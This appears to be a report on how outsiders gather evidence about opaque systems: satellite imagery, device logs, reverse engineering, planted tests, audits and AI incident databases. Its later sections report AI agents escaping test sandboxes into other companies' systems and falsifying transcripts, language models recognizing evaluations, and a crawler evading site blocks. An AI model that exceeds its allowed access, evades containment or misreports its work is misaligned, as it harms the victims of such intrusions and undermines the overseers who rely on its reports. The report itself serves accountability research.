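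The EU's satellite image delays were harder to notice. In July, after a US request, it published a decision to delay images of the Gulf of Oman. It withdrew the decision two weeks later, but the delay continued. In *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, Williams (2026) analyzed when images became available and found that another delay had covered Gaza since March. An EU spokesperson told him that this delay was a response to threats from the war with Iran and was unrelated to events in Gaza. A week later, the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" to AFP but would not confirm which areas they covered.

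A 24-hour delay does little harm to a radar damage map, because analysts compare images taken days apart. It matters more to a reporter checking a demolition on the day it happens. Losing sharp photographs is more serious, because analysts need them to check the marks on the radar map. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes how losing them also makes it harder to identify what kind of building stood at a site and what weapon hit it. Investigators can still use withheld images if a company releases them later, but if no satellite photographed the site at the time, there is no image to release.

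There is a real security argument for these limits, since US officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. But early in the war, such images had also revealed more damage to US bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged, and had helped journalists trace the strike on a school in Minab. The government could ask for the same restrictions to protect troops or to avoid embarrassment, so the request is weak evidence of which motive mattered more. A restriction on a whole region, like a secrecy law, also makes the absence of any one image uninformative.

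Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that the restrictions worked, because Chinese and other companies soon offered pictures of the same places. Outsiders should be able to buy those images too, but they have to consider what a Chinese company might withhold or alter. Where possible, they can compare the company's pictures with older American ones or with free radar data, which would reveal a crude alteration such as a missing building.

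## Device logs, reverse engineering and planted tests

Satellite images show what a weapon did to a building, but not what a computer detected or decided beforehand. To learn that, outsiders need the computer's records or code, or a way to give it inputs they control and watch how it responds.

### The missing Tesla crash data

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. The software steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and looked away to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

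After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs data from its cameras and software into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into a video that shows what the car detected and where it planned to go. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and began asking for this data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found camera footage and some logs but concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

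The plaintiffs then recovered it from the car.

1. In August 2024 they obtained two of the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them as evidence.
2. Their technical adviser, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected when Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer. The car had marked its copy of the snapshot for deletion. Data marked this way stays in memory until something overwrites it, and starting the computer could have set off an update that did so.
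3. The two sides agreed on terms for access, and the hacker worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the computer's memory.
4. Within minutes he found the key data and a confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. It said it had searched by the identification numbers it normally uses and found nothing. Judge Beth Bloom called this a negligent failure but was not persuaded that Tesla had willfully withheld the data or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analyzing the data.

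Some of the evidence is harder to explain as a failed search. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports testimony from an Autopilot engineer that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. That would suggest the deletion was deliberate, but not why it was done. The article also describes how a police investigator took both computers to a Tesla service center two months after the crash, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. An investigator who needs the manufacturer's help to read a device can lose control of the evidence in the process.

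The snapshot is strong evidence of what the software detected. In the video made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and plans a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the same video showed he would have had time to react if he had been watching. The snapshot can't settle the dispute, because it records when the software detected the Tahoe, not when an attentive driver could have seen it or what a reasonably designed car would have done.

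In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It ordered the company to pay $43 million of the $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, a total of $243 million (Michigan Public, 2025). In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that there had been no cover-up and that the dispute over the data had inflamed the jury and was irrelevant to whether the car was defective. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

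Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Business groups filed another brief the same day. A ruling for Tesla on the law would not change the snapshot's record of what the car detected.

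Outsiders can use this method only if they can get hold of the device. Cruise owned the driverless car that dragged a woman in San Francisco, so it controlled the car's memory as well as its own servers. Even owning the device may not be enough. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### A police app from Xinjiang

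Reverse engineering means taking software apart to learn how it works. Outsiders need a copy of the program, but not its author's cooperation. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined a phone app that police and other officials used in Xinjiang, the region of northwest China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app connects officials to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a central system that combines data about residents and flags people for investigation.

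The organization obtained the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The researchers recreated some of the screens an official would see and read the code behind those they couldn't recreate. They had good reasons to think the app was genuine. At the time, its developer belonged to the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiary supplied the central system, and a person who knew the app recognized the screenshots.

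| What the app revealed | What it left unknown |
|---|---|
| It told officials to record details such as a person's height, blood type and political affiliation | How many people's details they recorded |
| It listed 36 "person types" for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp | How much each of these counted in the central system |
| It sent officials to investigate people for reasons such as staying abroad "for too long" | How the central system selected them, and how often it was wrong |
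| It had a menu option for recording data about people "in political education camps" | Which of them were there because of the system |

The left column is strong evidence of policy, because developers had to write each field and menu deliberately, but it is weaker evidence of practice. For example, the app contained code for logging in by facial recognition, but Human Rights Watch established that this code didn't work. The two sample investigations in the code were also invented. Interviews provided some evidence of practice. Former residents said that police had stopped them and checked their phones, which matches the app's instructions to officials.

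The researchers had no password and did not connect to the central system's servers, so that system remained "largely a black box." They thought much of it worked by simple rules, such as sending someone to investigate when a car's driver is not its registered owner. That is plausible, but they couldn't rule out something more complex from the app alone, because an official would receive the same instruction whether a simple rule or a complicated score had produced it.

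In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the *China Cables*, a set of leaked classified Chinese documents. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to "education and training." The Chinese embassy in London called the documents a fabrication. If the documents are genuine, they connect the platform's output to detention on a large scale, which outsiders could not establish from the code alone. They don't show how the platform chose those people, or how many of them officials would have detained without it.

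### Cloudflare's unlisted websites

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, ran a planted test on Perplexity, an AI search service. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was reading pages they had closed to it.

A website can ask automated programs to stay away by listing its rules in a file called robots.txt, and it can use a firewall to refuse requests from named programs. But a program can ignore the file or change the name it gives. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes the following test of what Perplexity did.

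1. They bought several new domain names and put pages on them. No search engine had indexed the sites, and the team had not made them public anywhere people could find them.
2. They barred all automated programs in robots.txt and set the firewall to block the two programs that Perplexity publicly says it uses.
3. They asked Perplexity questions about the sites.

Perplexity gave detailed answers about what was on the pages. If the test had used an established website, Perplexity might have gotten the contents from a search engine's copy or from another site that quoted them. Because the site was new and unlisted, the most likely explanation is that someone fetched the pages for Perplexity. The service could also have guessed the contents from the domain name, but a tester can make this very unlikely by putting a random six-digit code on each page, since the chance of guessing one code is one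 in a million.

Two comparisons strengthen the result. First, the team ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its program stopped after reading a robots.txt file that disallowed it, and also stopped when robots.txt allowed it but the site showed it a block page. Second, the team had seen requests to the test sites from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. When they blocked that program too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and lost details of the original pages, which is good evidence that the disguised program had been supplying those details.

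Perplexity disputed the findings. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Cloudflare's post was a sales pitch, that its screenshots showed no access to content and that the program it named was not Perplexity's. In its post *Agents or Bots? Making Sense of AI on the Open Web* (2025), the company argued that fetching a page because a user asked about it differs from crawling, in which a program collects pages in bulk. It also said Cloudflare had blamed it for 3 to 6 million daily requests that came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

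The argument about users has some merit, because Cloudflare's staff asked the questions, and so the test doesn't show that Perplexity collects pages nobody has asked about. No test can answer whether robots.txt should bind a program acting for a user, since that is a question about rules. But the sites had also blocked Perplexity's declared programs with a firewall, and the details still appeared in its answers.

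Perplexity's objection about BrowserBase concerns Cloudflare's figure of 3 to 6 million requests a day. Cloudflare took that figure from its own traffic data, using machine learning and network signals to identify the disguised program, and outsiders can't check that identification. If Perplexity is right, the figure could be far too high, but the test would still show that a program working for Perplexity, whoever ran it, had read the blocked pages.

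Cloudflare sells tools for blocking such programs, so it had a commercial interest in the result, and Corral and colleagues don't say how many sites or questions they used. Anyone can repeat the test cheaply with a few new domain names, though the result might now differ, since the team expected the behavior to change once their post was public.

### Estimating how many sexualized images Grok made

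Outsiders can sample a system's published output without querying the system. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. For *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days. It classed about 65 percent of the sample as sexualized, which implies a total of about 3 million sexualized images.

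A sample of 20,000 is less than half a percent of the total, but the margin of error depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. With 95 percent confidence, it is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) = 0.0066,

or about two-thirds of a percentage point. Sampling error could therefore change the estimate by only about 30,000 images in either direction. It matters more for rare categories. The Center also estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children in a sexualized way. Each image in the sample represents 230 in the total, so this estimate rests on about 100 images, and the margin of error is roughly 20 percent.

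Classification is a much larger source of doubt than sampling. If one in ten of the images that the Center counted did not fit its definition, and it missed none that did, the true share would be 58.5 percent, which is 6.5 points lower than its estimate. That difference is ten times the sampling error, and a bigger sample would not reduce it. The Center's definition also included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and many people would not call every such picture sexualized. The New York Times estimated that month that at least 41 percent of 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover slightly different days and the Times counted only women. Both support a total of well over a million sexualized images.

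The sample also left out anything Grok did not post on X, such as images that users made privately in its separate app. Outsiders can't tell from an image alone whether the person in it is real or agreed to it, so 3 million is not a count of victims. The 65 percent also doesn't measure how often Grok complied with such requests, because outsiders could not count the ones it refused, though xAI could do so from its logs.

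The company had responded to the wider scandal before the estimate appeared. On January 9 X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Elon Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. xAI answered press questions with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies." None of these statements includes a competing count. Musk's statement also doesn't contradict the Center's figure for children, because an image can be sexualized without nudity. The Center has long opposed X, which sued it in 2023 over earlier research and lost in the trial court, so the Center's choice of definition deserves scrutiny. Another group could check that choice by classifying a sample of the same public posts.

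### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

The Grok estimate used images that the system had already made for ordinary users. In a planted test, by contrast, the system may be able to detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years. In a US emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure to detect when a test was under way. It ran the pollution controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

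Gregory Thompson, Daniel Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reports that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory, and repeating that test would never have exposed the problem because they would have passed every time. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment and the driving conditions could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

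The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted to using cheating software in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its cars for the next model year without an explanation. Moritz Contag and colleagues later found the mechanism by reverse engineering the engine software (*How They Did It*, 2017). They analyzed more than 900 versions and found a potential cheating function in over 400.

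AI systems can also recognize tests. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues attacked two popular methods for identifying the features a model relies on. Both methods make many slightly altered copies of a real case and see how the model's answers change. The copies often combine features in ways that no real person would. Slack and colleagues built a system that detected such copies. It based its answers on race for real people and on a harmless feature for the detected copies, so the explanations often failed to identify race as the main influence.

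Language models can often recognize a test without being programmed to. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test conversations from real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. This doesn't prove that models behave differently when tested, but outsiders can't assume that they behave the same on the grounds that models can't recognize a test.

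### What an operator can hide from a remote audit

In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020), Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan showed that an explanation from a remote service proves little. They compare such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their race but blames their shoes.

Suppose a loan applicant can see her own data, the decision and the reason given for it, but not the model. The lender may legitimately use some of her data, such as her income, but not her race. If she earns $30,000 and the lender refuses her because of her race, it can tell her that it refuses everyone who earns less than $31,000. That rule uses only legitimate data and is consistent with her refusal, so nothing she can see contradicts it. The lender can invent such a rule for any single decision, so no single explanation, however detailed, can prove that it didn't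 discriminate.

Two decisions can show that a lender is lying when it claims to use only legitimate data. If two applicants have identical legitimate data and the lender accepts one and refuses the other, no fixed rule based only on that data can explain both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan found that outsiders were unlikely to find such a pair in practice. Real applicants are seldom identical in every legitimate respect.

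A tester can instead create pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race. If race changes the lender's decision for 2 percent of applicants, the tester would need about 150 pairs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one pair with different decisions. This works only if the lender treats the test applications like real ones. A lender that spots two nearly identical applications can give both the same answer.

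Auditors can't solve this problem by choosing their questions cleverly. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot and colleagues considered an operator that can't change the answers it has already given an auditor but can change its model everywhere else. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions estimates a property such as the gap in approval rates between two groups better than random sampling. The auditor can't reliably infer from the answers it has received how such a model treats the cases it hasn't asked about.

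*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), by Jade Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, studies an operator that recognizes the auditor and gives it special answers. The paper proposes that the auditor ask about cases where it already knows the correct answer. An operator that changes its answers to look fair will then often have to give wrong ones, which the auditor can notice.

Suppose an insurer normally approves 80 percent of men's claims and 60 percent of women's. An auditor submits 500 claims from each group, and the insurer recognizes them as a test. To make the rates equal, it approves 100 women's claims that it would normally refuse. If independent doctors have already judged those claims invalid, the auditor will see 100 wrong approvals among the 1,000 decisions. The insurer can therefore hide more of the gap if the auditor accepts more errors as normal.

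The defense fails if the insurer knows the auditor's test cases, for instance because they come from a public dataset. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the insurer could then prepare answers that look both accurate and fair. The defense can also fail if the insurer's ordinary refusals are wrong. If the 100 women's claims were valid, approving them for the audit makes the insurer look more accurate as well as fairer, so checking its decisions against the known answers doesn't expose the manipulation.

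To catch an insurer that does this, the auditor needs to know how it treats people it doesn't recognize as testers. Real customers could submit claims on the auditor's behalf, or hand over decisions they have already received, as the Uber drivers did with their pay records. The auditor must compare similar claims, since the insurer could otherwise attribute any difference to the claims themselves. An insurer could still treat customers differently once it suspected they were helping an audit, so decisions it made before the audit began are the hardest for it to manipulate.

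## AI incident databases and compulsory incident reports

An audit or a planted test usually covers one system. To learn how AI fails across many operators, outsiders collect cases in incident databases, mostly from news reports. Some governments also require operators to report certain incidents to a regulator.

### How a news story becomes an entry

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. He modeled it on aviation, where studying past accidents made airlines safer. The steps below come from the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The example is the database's *Incident 1492*, which covers the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026.

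1. Submission. Someone enters a news story's text, author and date in a web form. The Minab entry has two stories, from the Washington Post and the Guardian.
2. Inclusion. An editor checks that the story describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a real or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. The AI must also have played a causal part, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it.
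3. Merging. If the database already covers the event, the editor attaches the story to the existing entry. Stories about a later lawsuit or official inquiry go there too.
4. Summary. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using words such as "reportedly" for unproven claims.
5. Classification. The editor tags the alleged developer, the organization that used the system and the people harmed. Software may then add risk categories.

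The editor of the Minab entry wrote that a "purportedly" AI-enabled system was "reportedly" implicated. The automatic classification omits these qualifiers. It lists AI as the main cause and puts the strike under "lack of capability or robustness," although the headline of the attached Guardian article begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing." Anyone who counts incidents by category will count the strike as one that AI caused. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), from a project that uses language models to sort the database's reports, describes a pilot study comparing eight models with expert reviewers.

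Atherton and McGregor say that the database records public allegations without independently judging every claim. An entry therefore adds no evidence beyond the stories attached to it, so a researcher who wants to know whether AI contributed to a harm has to read those stories.

Editors must also decide whether to record a harm as one incident or several. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. It is also unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues consider some uncertainty about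 cause and harm unavoidable. One of the database's classification schemes therefore separates known technical causes from possible ones.

### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to collect AI incidents from news articles. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models label each group an incident (actual harm), a hazard (plausible future harm) or unrelated. They then label each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. Another model writes a summary and looks for matching entries. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to end up in a separate entry.

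At least three of the monitor's entries cover the Minab strike. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) and *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) both focus on Maven. Its *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes the strike to an error by an AI system, "reportedly Claude." That entry gives a death toll of 165 to 180, but the monitor labels it a hazard on the stated ground that no harm has occurred.

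The labeling rule probably produced this contradiction. The entry combines six Italian articles, most of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The software labeled three of them hazards, two background information, and one an incident. Only the explanation for the incident label mentioned a fatal targeting error. On the date of that entry, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike.

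The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, with several news stories attached. The OECD monitor has at least five entries, from *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) on July 21 to *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) on August 23. According to another OECD entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), agents breached other companies but none left OpenAI's network.

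The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can also merge unrelated events. One entry for December 1, 2026 combines a test on a simulated network in Britain with a real breach of Canadian government networks. The Canadian breach also has its own entry.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How it finds cases | People submit stories and editors decide | Software collects and sorts news |
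| Size | Entry numbers had passed 1,780 by late 2026 | About 19,533 entries on December 2, 2026 |
| Recent growth | 148 entries in May to July 2026 | About 24 entries a day since mid-September |
| What it counts | Harm and near harm | Harm and warnings of future harm |

The monitor is roughly eleven times as large, but it doesn't necessarily contain eleven times as many failures. Its entries for December 1 include a warning from Denmark's central bank about financial risks and a plan to put a data center in orbit.

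### Why a rising count does not show rising risk

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Atherton (2025) listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025 in *AI Incident Roundup*, compared with 148 for May to July 2026.

These figures don't show that AI became more dangerous to use, because an incident database records only incidents, not how many people use AI. If the number of users triples while incidents double, the risk per user falls by a third.

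The count also depends on how thoroughly editors search. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search older local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Without that search, the quarter's increase would have been about a third smaller.

Changes in data collection effort can also affect annual trends. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in the database's 2022 intake to limits on data collection. TIME's growth figure starts from that year, so part of the growth may reflect improved collection.

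The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. These trends are better evidence of what journalists cover than of which harms are becoming more common, because a theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises. For example, if reports of health incidents rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, their share would fall from 10 to 5 percent.

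Many harms never reach the news. For more than six years after the Barisha strike, no database could have listed it as an AI incident, because Maven's part in it was not public. English-language databases can miss cases that only local newspapers report, as the search in Kosovo showed. A company can settle a complaint privately before anyone files a lawsuit. Some harms are also too diffuse to make a story. A recommendation system might slightly worsen the information that millions of people see without any one of them noticing.

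Operators could fill some of these gaps but rarely do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database. Only 48 incidents had a report tagged as an official response, such as a statement from the developer or the organization using the system. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, and since then 5.8 percent of new incidents have had one. Some operators may have responded in statements that nobody tagged. Richards and colleagues also found that being able to identify the responsible company did not necessarily lead to more accountability.

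Legal risk may explain part of this silence. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's honest account of what went wrong can become evidence for people suing it. The companies that know most about AI failures therefore have a strong reason not to write them down.

### Estimating how many cases are missing

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. They then make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. Capture-recapture applies the same idea to lists of incidents. If one list has n₁ cases, another has n₂, and m cases are on both, the estimated total is

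N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a newspaper's list has 400 cases, a patients' group's list has 300, and 60 cases appear on both. The newspaper has found 60 of the group's 300 cases, or 20 percent. If it has also found 20 percent of all cases, the total is 400 / 0.2, or 2,000. The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 different cases, so an estimated 1,360 are on neither.

The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that rely on the same news break this assumption. Suppose journalists cover only 800 of the 2,000 cases, and both lists come entirely from news stories. The first list has half of those 800 cases, so it will contain about half of the second list's 300, or 150. The estimate is then

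400 × 300 / 150 = 800.

This estimate covers only the cases in the news. The other 1,200 could not have appeared on either list, so the overlap provides no information about them. If both lists are also more likely to include famous cases, the overlap might rise to 200, and the estimate would fall to 600.

Missed matches can push the estimate the other way. If an analyst recognizes only 40 of the 60 shared cases in the first example, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. Applying the method to the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would raise both problems, because the two share news as a source and the monitor often splits one event into several entries. They also define incidents differently. No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of AI incidents.

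Researchers have used capture-recapture analysis to estimate war deaths. In *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (The Lancet, 2025), Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues compared hospital lists, an online survey and social media obituaries. They estimated that 64,260 people had died of traumatic injuries by June 30, 2024, with a 95 percent range of 55,298 to 78,525. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 37,877, about 41 percent fewer.

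With three lists, the researchers could account for some dependence between them, for instance if families who posted obituaries were also more likely to answer the survey. They could not correct for people who had no chance of being on any list, such as members of families with no survivors to report their deaths. A similar study of AI incidents would need at least one source that doesn't rely on the news, such as complaints to a regulator.

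### Compulsory reports

A legal duty to report can bring out cases that never make the news. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems. At least ten secondary systems add to the main one, so if one witness fails to report a collision, another may still report it. When an AI system fails, the operator may be the only one who knows, which leaves no one else to report it.

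Since 2021 a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration order has required makers and operators of automated driving and driver-assistance systems to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Each report therefore establishes that the system was in use shortly before the crash, which outsiders could not establish for the strikes in Somalia. A version of the order that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death.

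The agency publishes data from the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, while Waymo generally made its own public. Without the written account, a reader may learn that a robotaxi was in a low-speed collision but not that another driver ran into it while it was parked.

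The crash reports don't include miles driven, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. If one company reports 50 crashes in 100 million miles and another reports 10 in 2 million, the second has a fifth as many crashes but ten times the rate. Companies also differ in how they learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while another carmaker may hear about a crash only if a customer complains. Tesla could therefore report more crashes per car even if its system were equally safe.

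A compulsory report can also be incomplete. Cruise left the dragging of the woman in San Francisco out of its first report under this order, but the order gave the regulator grounds to penalize the company once the omission became known.

Newer laws cover the developers of advanced AI models. California's SB 53 requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

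| | US crash order | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2021 | January 2026 | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline | Five days for the most serious crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| What the public sees | Data on each crash, with redactions | Anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 | The act does not require publication |

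The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main rules for most of these systems until December 2027, so the duty will probably have little effect before then. Neither these reporting duties nor the two laws' whistleblower rules cover an army's targeting software.

Wei and Heim note that a reporting system can aim to help an industry learn or to hold companies responsible, but seldom does both well. A company that expects a fine has reason to reveal as little as the law allows, but it may be more candid if it expects only advice. If the reports are confidential, outsiders must trust the regulator to notice what a company left out.

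### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had reached other organizations' systems from test environments. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. It made the attack public on July 16, according to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). A victim with poorer logs might not have noticed the attack or been able to trace it. Later that month, Reuters cited an executive who said an agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs.

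Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts, and its first search missed one. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), the company faulted a test in which Claude was told it had no internet access but was connected to the live internet. The test also gave a fictional target the same name as a real website.

An organization whose systems Claude entered could search its own logs for traces once it knew which period to check. An outsider would need the test instructions and transcripts to check Anthropic's explanation, and even those might not show whether Claude had realized the target was real. Tim Hua argued that the three models in the July disclosure had rationalized their actions, and urged Anthropic to examine their internal states before deciding what they had believed. At the end of August, METR was planning an independent review.

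It isn't clear that SB 53 would have required either company to report these incidents. Most of its categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which might qualify. But the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and an outsider could dispute that decision only if they already knew about the incident.

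### Using a database as evidence

One well-documented entry is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. According to the AI Incident Database, delivery robots from two companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago within two days in March 2026. One of the robots had reportedly failed to detect glass. A city considering such robots could ask every supplier how its machines detect glass. An investigator could use the entries to find witnesses and original reports.

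Richards and colleagues argue that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures than for learning their technical causes, because news stories rarely include enough technical detail.

The number of database entries can't show which operator is safer. At least six of the new entries for May to July 2026 concern Waymo's robotaxis and two concern those of its competitor Zoox, but Waymo has a much larger fleet, and its crashes may attract more attention from journalists. Even a minimum count of incidents should include only those that someone has verified.

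Finding no entries for a system is good evidence of safety only if its failures would probably have become public. Failures of a popular chatbot often become public, but failures of an insurer's software are much less likely to. If a serious failure of such software had a 5 percent chance of reaching the database, someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that one had happened should lower that estimate only to about 49 percent after finding no entry.

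## Standards of proof when one side holds the evidence

Even when an investigator knows how strong the evidence is, whether it is strong enough depends on how the finding will be used. A newspaper can correct a mistaken story about an insurer's software, but a court cannot give back ten years that someone wrongly spent in prison. Legal systems therefore set different standards of proof for different decisions.

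| Standard | Who uses it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | UN fact-finding missions, and International Criminal Court judges considering an arrest warrant | Publishing a finding, calling for further investigation, arresting a suspect |
| Balance of probabilities (in the US, "preponderance of the evidence") | Civil courts in most English-speaking countries | Ordering someone to pay compensation |
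| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal courts | Convicting and punishing someone |

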